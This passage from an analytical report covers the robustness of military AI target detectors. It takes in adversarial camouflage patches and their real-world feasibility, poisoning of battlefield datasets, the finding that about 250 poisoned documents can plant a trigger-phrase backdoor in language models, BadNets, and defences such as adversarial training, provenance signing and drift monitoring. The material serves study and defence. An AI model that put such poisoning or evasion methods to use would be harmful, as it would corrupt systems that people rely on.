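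Shrestha and colleagues also found that such patterns are hard to reuse. Patterns designed separately for each picture succeeded in all 24 pictures tested, but a single printable pattern used for every vehicle, height and position succeeded in only 42% of them. An army cannot repaint a truck for each frame of the enemy's video, so demonstrations on single pictures greatly overstate the danger.

Finally, they printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 13% with 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted 12%, so the trial could not show that the decal works less well in print than in simulation. The photographs also came from only seven poses, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent attempts.

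Scale models are common in this research. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 toy cars. Toy cars are cheap and safe to photograph, but tests on them leave out mud, engine heat and the effect of viewing a vehicle through a kilometre of hazy air.

### The dispute over how practical such patterns are

The strongest case against worrying about adversarial patches is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the American research organisation RAND. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attached patches to a Jeep and drove it through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They too gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detectors. Digitally inserted patches reduced detection almost to zero, but printed ones stopped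 working once the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres).

| Trial | Vehicles | Height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three real cars | 40 m and 60 m | Average scores fell by 25% to about 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One real Jeep | Up to about 120 m | Patches misled the detectors only below about 30 m |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models | Equivalent of 19 m to 49 m | No success in 21 attempts |

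The first two results differ partly because Du and colleagues knew in advance where the cars would be and how high the camera was. An army hiding a parked vehicle from a satellite with a predictable orbit might know nearly as much, but a truck driver hunted by drones would not.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from surveillance aircraft at realistic distances would take a patch the size of a football field. They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of frames would not protect a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for software to follow it. This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame, which is unlikely because successive frames are nearly identical. If all 30 frames in each second succeeded or failed together, the average wait would be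 100 seconds, and a vehicle could reach cover in that time.

Their other main argument is that simple attacks often work better than sophisticated ones. They tested this on a program that identifies speakers in intercepted recordings, which was right 82% of the time on untouched Mandarin clips. Its accuracy fell to 70% under a sophisticated attack, to 56% with added static, and to 32% when they slightly reduced the sampling rate. Russia's use of tyres and paint fits this argument well. The argument is a reason to worry less about computer-designed patches, but it also means that an enemy without any AI researchers can do serious damage.

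Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection. In another of their experiments, on tiny pictures of everyday objects, an attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. But both attackers could alter every pixel, which nobody can do to a real landscape.

The study left out decoys and assumed an enemy watching from a distance. Both gaps matter more now than in 2022. Attack drones in Ukraine fly right up to their targets. At 30 metres a second, a drone heading straight for a truck covers the last 30 metres in one second. A patch that works only at that range would not hide the truck from a search, but it could disturb the drone's final correction. A drone that loses sight of the truck for that second but holds its course would probably still hit it.

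Researchers have since made patterns less conspicuous and less dependent on knowing the target model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes camouflage that blends better with a vehicle's surroundings and carries over to detectors not used to design it, although the method does not model the vehicle's shape in three dimensions. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. In digital tests, a version designed against one detector hid the wearer from that detector 93% of the time, but from two others only 40% and 56% of the time. The simulated cameras viewed the wearer from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the clothing would work against a drone overhead.

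Other sensors may be easier to deceive than RAND's results suggest. The sophisticated audio attack in Zhang and colleagues' study failed when transmitted by radio. But *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) reports that specially designed signals, even when transmitted by radio, misled detectors that recognise drones by their radio emissions. The signals worked at several distances, while random noise had a negligible effect. In this simplified test, the drone being hidden stayed on one known channel.

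On present evidence, printed patches are a minor threat to aircraft that search from high altitude, but it is unsettled how much they threaten drones at close range. Cheap camouflage and decoys are a much larger problem for both. RAND also did not examine attacks through computer networks, which do not depend on altitude, weather or ink. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes such attacks as often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can get into the network.

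### How false material could get into a military dataset

Whitty mentions a cyberattack on a database as one way to tamper with training data. But an enemy may not need to break in, because military datasets include a lot of material from outside sources.

An army may train its AI on videos that enemy soldiers post online or on recordings from captured drones. The enemy can choose or alter this footage but does not normally control the labels that the army adds. A contractor who labels images controls the labels but not the images, and could mark one kind of launcher as a truck. Most of Ukraine's volunteer and company annotators were surely honest, but an enemy would need to recruit only one of them or steal one password.

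More than 30 companies train models on the shared data in Avengers Labs, so one tampered batch could affect many products. The platform also bans copying frames, which makes it harder for an outside engineer to notice tampering.

An enemy can also corrupt pretrained models, because their developers usually gathered the images from the web and an army cannot check them all. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign model to mistake stop signs for speed limits whenever a particular sticker was present. Part of this hidden behaviour survived when they retrained the model for another task, and the sticker still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25%. A company that adapts a free model to combat footage could therefore inherit a hidden fault even if nobody has tampered with the footage.

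The enemy also controls much of what drones film. An army that followed Whitty's advice to change its equipment's appearance could leave its launchers in one colour for a year and repaint them the night before an offensive. The other side's footage and labels would all be genuine, but a model trained on them would have learned the old colour.

Normal procurement might not catch any of this. According to Browne and Bailey, traditional reviews of whether military technology is ready for use do not check whether its training data are suitable.

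### Poisoning with a few hundred examples

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much poisoned text it takes to corrupt a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable values) and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large collections harder to corrupt.

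The result makes sense for a rare trigger, because a clean document without the phrase gives the model no evidence about what should follow it. Adding a million such documents therefore does little to weaken the false rule. Random labelling errors are different, because the correct labels on similar examples outweigh them.

If the same number applied to Ukraine's five million labelled frames, an attacker would have to corrupt one frame in 20,000. Someone who checked 10,000 frames at random would have about a 61% chance of finding no corrupted ones. The model would also score normally on a test set that did not contain the trigger.

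But the number may not apply to detectors. The trigger phrase was identical every time, whereas a mark on a vehicle looks different depending on angle, distance, mud and light, so a detector might need many more examples to learn it. The attacker would also have to get altered pictures, false labels or both past the people who choose and annotate frames. And teaching a detector to miss one type of vehicle without affecting its other detections could be harder than the simple task of teaching a model to produce gibberish.

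Some differences between military detectors and language models favour the attacker. Training on a small collection usually repeats each frame many times, which gives the model more chances to learn from a poisoned one. An army that adapts a pretrained detector with 10,000 images would also have far fewer clean examples than there are documents in a language model's training data. *BadNets* showed that models that recognise road signs can learn hidden rules, but it did not show how few poisoned examples a modern military detector would need to learn one.

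The developers of a platform such as Avengers Labs could safely measure how many altered frames it takes to corrupt a model. They would add a harmless mark to copies of 50, 250 and 1,000 frames, train an isolated model on each set, and check which models react to the mark. Repeating the test with collections of different sizes would show whether a larger collection gives any protection.

### Training on deception and combining sensors

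The most direct defence against misleading inputs is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled examples of the deception to the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested it against corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar. When they simulated a reflector at the centre of each vehicle in radar images, a detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images brought its average precision back up to 56%.

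The recovery is impressive, but the enemy in the experiment used the same simulated trick before and after. A real enemy could change the size or number of reflectors. Earlier work with photographs also found that training on deliberately deceptive images can lower accuracy on some other images. A developer who adds zebra-striped trucks to the training data should therefore check that the new model still recognises green ones.

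The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called GARD in 2019 because existing defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind. GARD paid for research into broader defences and for public tools to test them. The problem remains open. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, later work by the US standards institute NIST describes existing defences as "incomplete at best".

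In 2025, DARPA began SABER, which aims to create a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions, using physical, electronic and cyber methods together. Such attacks are closer to the testing buyers need than more trials on altered photographs. If SABER published even rough figures for how often its attacks succeed, by distance and sensor, they could settle much of the dispute that RAND began.

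Adding sensors makes deception more expensive, because a printed pattern does not fool radar. How much it helps depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar each detect 80% of vehicles independently and raise false alarms in 2% of empty scenes. Striped paint then cuts the camera's rate to 20%:

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Found before the paint | Found after the paint | False alarms in empty scenes |
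|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 90% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Any one sensor reports it | 99% | 97% | 5.9% |

The second rule almost cancels the effect of the paint but produces about 50 times as many false alarms. In practice, sensors also fail together. A net that blocks heat as well as light defeats two sensors at once, and a wet night can degrade both.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of a simple vote among sensors with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify the woman correctly, and the software discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a continuous track of each object, even when its label changes. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections stay consistent from frame to frame, since a patch may cause unusual jumps.

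An expendable drone often has a single camera, so its makers may have to rely on cheaper measures. RAND's advice includes analysing the same image at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size usually fails at another. Keeping spare models in case the enemy steals the current one is less attractive if each must be trained on separate data. When Zhang and colleagues split a dataset among three models, the models' accuracy under attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on the whole dataset.

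### Provenance and signatures

None of these defences removes a poisoned frame. To do that, an army needs to know where each frame came from and who has changed it. In May 2025 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published *AI Data Security*, which recommends using reliable sources, recording where data came from, checking that files have not changed and digitally signing trusted versions.

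To sign a file, software first reduces it to a short code, called a hash, that changes if even one pixel does. It then signs the hash with a key that only the signer holds. Anyone can later check that the file still matches the signed hash. The signature has to cover the label as well as the video, or an attacker could change the label on a tank without altering the video.

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that its contents were accurate then. If a camera signs its footage, a video of a plywood decoy tank will also have a valid signature. A dishonest annotator with a valid key can sign false labels, and a captured recording or a clip from social media may have no trustworthy signature.

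Provenance records help with some of these cases by narrowing the search. Suppose 500 contributors each supplied 10,000 frames to a collection, and one of them tampered with 250. Without those records, a reviewer would have to inspect about 60,000 random frames for a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered frame. If the records showed that only 20 contributors came from outside the armed forces, and the tamperer was one of them, checking 120 random frames from each would give the same chance with only 2,400 frames. The army could then use the records to remove that contributor's whole batch and find every model trained on it. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a tampered frame, and checking only outside contributors would miss tampering by someone inside the forces.

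Protecting the network comes first, because an intruder who can replace the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

### Combat footage that already contains deception

Supporters of combat data can fairly say that the footage already shows much of the enemy's deception, such as nets and stripes. Zhang and colleagues note that an enemy who sets out decoys also gives the other side examples it can immediately use for training.

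This works only if somebody recognises the deception. If a decoy fools both the detector and the annotator, the annotator labels it as a tank, and the next model trained on that data learns to attack more decoys. The attack may not reveal the mistake, because the drone's own video ends on impact. Footage of the wreckage from a second drone, or a report from a soldier who later reaches it, can show what the right label is.

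Successful hiding is even harder to learn from, because annotators can't label the vehicles they miss. Suppose 100 vehicles hide under old nets and 100 under better ones, and annotators find 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. The better nets cover half of the hidden vehicles but only one in seven of the labelled ones.

Developers can reduce the shortage of examples of hidden vehicles by going back to old video once they learn where a vehicle was hidden. If a launcher fires from a wood that looked empty, the frames from an hour earlier become valuable examples. An army can also hide captured enemy vehicles under copies of the enemy's nets and film them, since it knows exactly where they are.

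It is less clear whether training on old disguises helps a detector recognize new ones. A developer could train one detector on footage with nets and cages and another on the same number of frames without them, then test both on the striped and swirled trucks, which appear in neither training set. If the first did clearly better, models would be learning something general about disguised vehicles from combat footage. If both did equally badly, each new paint pattern would require new data.

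## Methods of collecting, labelling and testing data that are meant to improve robustness

Many of the failures described so far happened without enemy deception. Soldiers used a detector in conditions that its training data did not cover and in which nobody had tested it. Developers have well-known practices for preventing this, from listing the first requirements to retraining a model already in use. There is little direct evidence that these practices work on combat footage, so the case for them is based largely on statistics and on experiments with ordinary images.

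### Deciding what the system has to handle

A project should start with a written specification of the conditions in which the system must work, which safety engineers call the operational design domain. For a truck detector, it might list flight heights from 50 to 300 metres, daylight and thermal cameras, snow, rain and camouflage nets, and set a minimum recall and a maximum false-alarm rate for each condition. Without this list, a team cannot tell whether a condition is missing from its data by mistake or because the system was never meant to cover it.

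Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a road-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, so nobody should rely on the detector in China. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it, in which case the developers need more data. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose poor training settings, in which case they need to change the training.

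The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires the specification to also describe the training and test data, including how they are distributed. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but this is often impossible with machine learning. No line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "find trucks in snow", so the team has to show that its training method and data together produce that result.

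There seems to be no published comparison of military projects with and without such a specification. It is mainly useful for the later steps, because a team needs a list of conditions before it can look for missing data or report the condition in which the system performs worst. The list can't include disguises that the enemy has not yet invented, so Britain also requires developers to show that the system behaves safely when it encounters something outside its domain.

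### Filling the gaps

Once the team has a specification, annotators can tag each clip with its conditions, and the team can count the clips for each condition and look for more of the scarce ones. The earlier example, which crossed 50 vehicle types with six terrains and four other conditions, had 108,000 combinations, far too many to collect. But about 300 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every *pair* of conditions at least once, such as each vehicle in each terrain and each sensor in each kind of weather. Testing on these combinations would reveal a model that fails on thermal images of snow, but could miss one that fails only when a particular launcher is under a net and filmed with a thermal camera.

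According to CSIS, Avengers Labs already lets drone makers request footage that matches their product's flight altitude, camera type and resolution. This helps prevent the kind of sensor mismatch that caused the US Air Force's target recogniser to fail.

The software that helps Ukrainian analysts choose which live video to watch gives low priority to drones flying over relatively empty fields. This saves the analysts time, but a training set drawn from the video they watched would contain too few of the empty landscapes in which false alarms occur.

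The best evidence for filling gaps in training data comes from the experiment with photographs and artistic renditions. Adding the missing renditions helped greatly and barely reduced accuracy on photographs, but the benefit of adding more shrank quickly once the gap was partly filled.

The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that rare classes may need to make up a larger share of the training data than they do of the real world. This helps a model recognise them but distorts its confidence. Suppose that rocket launchers are one in five vehicles in training but one in 100 at the front. A score of 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1 in the training mix, then has to be adjusted for the new mix:

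4 × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.16

Odds of 0.16 to 1 equal a probability of about 14%. A team that enlarges a rare class therefore needs to correct the scores before setting a threshold.

### Labelling the uncertain cases first

Active learning is a way to choose which data to label when the labelling budget is limited. The team trains a first model on the frames it has already labelled, runs the model on unlabelled video, and sends annotators the frames with the least certain predictions. It then retrains the model with the new labels and repeats the process.

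In an archive of 100,000 frames, 1,000 might show a vehicle under a net. A team that labels 1,000 frames at random will get about 10 of these. If the first model is uncertain about 60% of the netted frames and 4% of the others, it will flag 4,560 frames. If the team labels 1,000 of those at random, it will get about 130 netted vehicles, which is 13 times as many useful examples for the same amount of labelling.

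But annotators never see the other 400 netted frames, because the model classifies them as woodland with high confidence. Active learning would also have missed most of the errors made by the Air Force's overconfident recogniser. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen frames gives annotators a chance to find such errors. The team should also take only one or two frames from each clip, since a model with low confidence on one frame will usually have low confidence on its neighbours.

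It is still unclear whether active learning is worth the effort for combat footage. In the nearest Ukrainian precedent, which concerns analysis rather than labelling, the team behind the video tool Vezha saves its more expensive analysis of recorded video for low-resolution and high-altitude footage, where people struggle most. A developer could test active learning by training one model on 10,000 frames chosen this way and another on 10,000 random frames, then comparing them on a separate random test set.

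### Keeping track of versions

Military datasets keep changing as crews send new footage and annotators correct old labels. With version control, a team saves each version of the dataset under a fixed number and records which version, code and settings produced each model. If the team discovers that annotators misread thermal images in March, it can find every model trained on those labels. The dataset's documentation should also state when and where crews recorded the footage, which cameras they used, what instructions the annotators followed and which conditions the footage does not cover.

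Such records help people find the cause of a failure and avoid using a model for the wrong task, though they do not make the model more accurate. In Britain, every model intended for real use must come with information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Whoever is responsible for the risk must understand these before anyone reuses or retrains the model. The data and their metadata must be controlled as strictly as the software.

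Records also have to reach the people who need them, which the analyst's remarks about the school in Minab never did.

New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They call for teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The rules concern AI that helps programmers write code, so it is unclear whether they cover the footage used to train a target recogniser.

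### What five million frames are worth

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a count of frames greatly overstates how much a collection contains. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with a simple formula:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of frames, m the number of frames in each clip, and r the correlation between frames of the same clip. Five million frames in clips of 500 make 10,000 clips. If r is 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.9 = 450.1, and the effective sample is about 11,100 independent images. The clip length and correlation are illustrative, since Ukraine has published neither.

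Labelling more frames from the same clips would hardly help. If annotators had labelled 10 frames from each clip instead of 500, they would have done 2% of the work. The collection would have 100,000 frames and an effective sample of about 11,000, which is only 1% smaller than with 500 frames per clip. Adding a thousand new clips would increase the effective sample by about 1,100.

Strictly speaking, the formula applies only to estimating an average, such as a detector's recall on a test set. It is only a rough guide for training, because a network can learn something from small changes of angle within a clip. It may also overstate the amount of independent data, because it treats clips as independent when many come from the same sector on the same day.

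The correction can change how much a buyer should trust a test result. Suppose a detector finds 70% of vehicles in 50,000 test frames. The margin of error would be 0.4 percentage points if the frames were independent. If they come from 100 clips of 500 frames each, the corrected sample size is 111 and the margin is 8.5 points. An improvement from 70% to 74% on that test could easily be chance.

Rare but serious errors are even harder to rule out. By the 3/n rule described earlier, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a detector mistakes ambulances for military trucks less than 1% of the time. If one error occurs, they need about 470 trials. Using 300 frames from one clip of an ambulance counts as little more than one trial, because the frames are not independent.

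### Testing on other days and in other places

Randomly splitting video frames between training and test sets can let a model score well by memorizing clips, even if annotators keep only a few frames from each clip. With five frames per clip and 80% of all frames in training, 99.8% of the test frames will have at least one frame from the same clip in the training set.

Splitting the data by clip keeps nearly identical frames from appearing in both the training and test sets, but two clips may still show the same tank on the same afternoon. A stricter method is to train on footage up to a certain date, leave out one sector, and test on later footage and on the omitted sector. Testing the two separately helps to explain a drop in accuracy. If recall falls from 85% to 76% on later footage from familiar sectors, but to 62% on footage of the omitted sector from the training period, the team should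 look first for footage from more places.

Scores fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test, showing how much a familiar test set can overstate a model's accuracy. The Avengers team's separate validation set is useful, but it would be a stronger test if its data also came from different dates and sectors from the training data.

A British directive calls for two kinds of test data. The developers use one set to decide when they have trained a model enough, and a separate team uses another, the verification data, to check the finished model. The directive recommends that subsets split from a single dataset have the same characteristics as the original, which suits the developers' set. It also recommends that verification data be collected separately where possible and include cases inside the model's domain, at its edge and outside it. A supplier that follows only the first recommendation could report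 a high score without having tested the model on data from a different place or season.

Testers should report a model's accuracy in its worst condition along with its average accuracy. A commander, for example, could have learned little from Maven's average accuracy about how it performed in bad conditions. But the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. If a model is truly 80% accurate in each of 20 conditions, and testers use 50 independent images for each, the lowest score will be about 69% on average. Testers can deal with this by publishing the number of independent encounters behind each score and retesting the model in its weakest few conditions on new footage.

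### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A detector can only assign the classes it was trained on, so it may label an unfamiliar machine a tank. Out-of-distribution detection adds a check of whether the scene resembles the training data. One common method stores the features that the network extracts from the training frames, measures how far a new frame's features are from the nearest stored ones, and raises a warning if the distance exceeds a limit. Developers set the limit using footage that is similar to the training data but was kept out of training, so that, for example, only 1% of those frames trigger a warning.

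At 30 frames a second, a false-warning rate of 1% produces an average of 18 false warnings a minute, which nobody would read. The share of frames that set off warnings over a whole flight is more useful. If it reaches 15%, the weather, the camera or the enemy's equipment has probably changed.

This check might have helped in the Air Force test, where the sensor and angle were new but the recogniser's confidence stayed high. It would help much less against a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar. A captured tank with a friendly crew would also pass as familiar. The check will also flag some frames that the detector gets right, such as one showing a striped truck that it still recognises as a truck.

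Someone has to decide in advance how to respond to a warning. Hodge and colleagues describe a plan that covers the immediate response, how to judge the seriousness of the problem and how to repair it. Software used by an analyst can flag an item for closer review. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot refer the decision to an operator, so its designers have to choose whether it breaks off the attack or carries on. Breaking off is safer for civilians, but the enemy could then prevent attacks by painting targets in unusual ways that trigger the warning.

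### Watching for drift and retraining

Monitoring for drift means looking for gradual changes over weeks or months. A team can track the inputs without labels, for example by recording how often frames set off warnings. To measure accuracy, it needs people to label a fresh random sample, including frames in which the detector reported nothing.

If recall is estimated from 100 independent encounters a week, a figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. A sudden fall to 60% would be obvious, but a loss of two points a month could go unnoticed for a long time. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 700 encounters a week, which a large platform could manage but probably not a small drone company.

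When monitoring reveals a problem, the usual remedy is to retrain the model. But a network that learns new examples can get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Britain therefore requires testers to check an updated model's existing abilities as well as its new ones. Browne and Bailey similarly warn that a system that was ready when an army fielded it can become "un-ready" after retraining.

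Ukrainian developers retrain their models often, but published figures are scarce. The clearest comes from the Zvook team, which takes a week to record a new drone's sound. CSIS reports that the team then upgrades all its listening stations remotely. No comparable figure seems to be public for image models. Engineers on Avengers Labs load a model onto a drone only after the model has passed checks, but Ukraine does not appear to have published what those checks are or how long they take.

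A remote upgrade can spread a fault as quickly as an improvement. Developers can reduce this risk by running the new model alongside the old one for a few days without showing soldiers its results, or by giving it to a few units first. They also need a way to restore the old version.

### What British and American rules require

The UK Ministry of Defence called JSP 936 its principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI in a 2025 report. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones:

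| Step | Status in Britain |
|---|---|
| Specify the operating conditions and data distributions | Must |
| Plan for sparse or missing data | Should |
| Keep separate training, test and verification data | Must |
| Collect verification data separately from training data | Should, where possible |
| Record where data came from | Must |
| Test across the whole domain, including realistic edge cases | Must |
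| Test old and new behaviour after an update | Must |
| Monitor conditions and performance in use | Must, at an "appropriate rate" |

The rules are demanding, but they set no minimum number of trials and no maximum interval between checks. In its cover note, the ministry also calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the necessary tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. PulseAugur lists a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical challenges of applying the directive.

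British companies that train models on Avengers Labs may find it especially hard to meet the provenance rule, which also covers third-party data. They cannot take the frames away to inspect them, so they will depend on Ukraine's ministry for much of the evidence.

In the United States, the main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it requires systems to be tested again if machine learning changes how they operate. This requirement is demanding for any army that wants to retrain its systems weekly.

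On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order's aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing. A Senate bill would instead write testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require the weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which would make failures easier to investigate.

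The United States also has fewer people to check the tests. The Pentagon's independent test office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. A reorganisation cut these to 30 within a month, and the number had recovered only to 45 by January 2026. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also cites GAO but gives the starting figure as 126.

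The office shortened its list of programmes to oversee from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose only from about 3.0 to 3.8. That average does not reflect the office's loss of expertise. According to the letter, some remaining staff now oversee kinds of warfare they do not specialise in, and the office lost its analysts from an outside research institute. By the end of July, the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

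Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had justified the cuts by saying the office slowed the delivery of good weapons. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that they had left staff with more work than they could handle. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Outsiders are now less likely to find out if an AI system was poorly tested, though none of this shows that any particular system was.

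Monitoring after deployment is also uneven. GAO questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse this. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

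### How much testing should an update get?

People far from a war may underestimate the argument for quick updates. Suppose that 100 enemy vehicles pass through a sector each day, and that the old model finds 60 of them and the updated one finds 75. Delaying the update for a week of testing then means 105 fewer detections. Suppose also that the update has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that cuts detections to 35 a day, and that developers need a week to notice it. Releasing the update at once still gains about 91 detections on average (0.95 × 105 − 0.05 × 175), so an army that counted only detections would skip the testing.

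According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth's memo of 28 September on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows temporary approvals if tests point to a low or manageable risk. Officials must also reuse another service's test results, and cannot repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. These rules make sense for an unchanged radar. Their effect on a system with a trained model depends on whether officials treat retraining as a material change, because earlier results come from tests of the model before it was retrained.

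The calculation in favour of speed also leaves out mistakes that extra detections cannot offset. If the hidden fault makes the model report ambulances as military trucks, finding 15 more real trucks a day does not make up for it. Tests for such errors take the longest because each needs hundreds of independent trials. Checking for 20 of them to the 1% standard would take about 6,000 trials per update, which fits Browne and Bailey's expectation that AI may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. They accept that this slows fielding but consider the delay worthwhile.

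Better test design removes some of the conflict. If testers run the old and new models on the same 1,000 independent encounters, they need to look only at the cases where the two disagree. If the new model is right in 60 of these and the old one in 30, the 3-point improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The testers could not have distinguished the same improvement from chance if they had used a different 1,000 encounters for each model. Once annotators have labelled the shared test set, a computer can run this comparison in minutes, but the team has to keep adding recent footage and retiring frames that developers know too well.

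How much testing an update needs also depends on what the model does. If the software only suggests where an analyst should look, an update can reasonably be released after a quick comparison, with fuller tests to follow, as long as the analyst has the time and a clear enough picture to reject mistakes. Nobody can reject the mistakes of a drone that chooses its own target after losing its radio link, so its update should pass the tests for dangerous errors before release, even if the old model keeps missing striped trucks in the meantime.

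Under the Pentagon's new plans for autonomous weapons, one task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Combining these jobs should make it faster to correct a model after a fault is found in the field. It also means the people who judge whether an update is ready would belong to the organisation waiting to use it.

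## Who should hold battlefield data and decide who trains on them

Developers need access to battlefield footage to fill gaps in their training data or to test a model on a new sector of the front. In many countries the footage stays with the company or military unit that recorded it. Kot and colleagues argue that this holds back the development of robust military AI, and that defence ministries should take charge of battlefield data and open them to all relevant suppliers. Nobody seems to have compared models developed under different access rules, so people argue for or against a rule based on how it changes the data that developers can use.

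### How access could change a model

A company that trains only on its own drones' flights has footage from a few cameras, over the sectors where its customers fight. Other companies' footage would add variety. In the experiments with photographs, variety improved robustness more than extra images of the same kind did. Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI says a company without battlefield data is "going to really struggle", in the Financial Times' *Ukraine’s ‘drone war’ hastens development of autonomous weapons*. Helsing, a German maker of AI-enabled drones, gets some access to this data through its government contracts, but a start-up without one has to find another source.

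Combining footage can do harm if the labels follow different rules. Suppose one company labels only tanks and another only trucks, and equal numbers of similar trucks appear in both collections. If a developer merges them, half the trucks will have a box around them and the other half will count as background. A network trained on the merged data will tend to give trucks a confidence near 0.5, even though both companies followed their own instructions. Common labelling rules would prevent this, but each part of the US defence department has its own vocabulary for data, according to Kot and colleagues.

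Whoever controls the footage can also compare suppliers' models on a common test. If one supplier reports 85% recall and another reports 80%, each on its own footage, a buyer cannot tell which model is better. A ministry with its own collection can run both models on the same frames.

### A club run by the ministry

Kot and colleagues base their proposal on the economics of shared goods. A litre of fuel is "rivalrous", because one truck's use of it leaves none for another. Battlefield data are mostly non-rivalrous, since any number of companies can train on the same frame without using it up. They are also hard to keep private, because anyone near the fighting can film it. But their military value falls if the enemy gets them, so states restrict access. Kot and colleagues therefore call them an "artificial club good", meaning that many can use them at once but only members are allowed to.

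The defence ministry would manage the club. It would decide who joins, set standards for formats and labels, record who uses the data, penalise misuse and provide arbitration for disputes over property rights. It would also give all relevant contractors equal access to the data and require them to test their systems on it before the ministry adopts those systems. The paper's practical argument for giving the ministry this role is that public money pays for the operations and equipment that produce the data. Its ethical argument is that a state must keep its weapons within the rules of war, such as the distinction between combatants and civilians, and so needs to oversee the data that shape those weapons.

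These are good reasons for public control, but they don't show that a ministry would look after the data better than a company. The outdated record of the school in Minab was in a government database. The US Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of its ships' sensor data, and a change in legal ownership would not recover the rest. Taddeo, one of the paper's authors, sits on the British defence ministry's advisory panel on AI ethics, as the paper declares, and the ministry would gain power under the proposal.

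Ukraine already runs something close to such a club. Herranz writes in *Battlefield Data for AI* that its licences can specify where and for how long a company may use the data, who monitors the work and whether subcontractors may take part. Herranz runs Pangeanic, which sells training data and presents itself as an ethical supplier.

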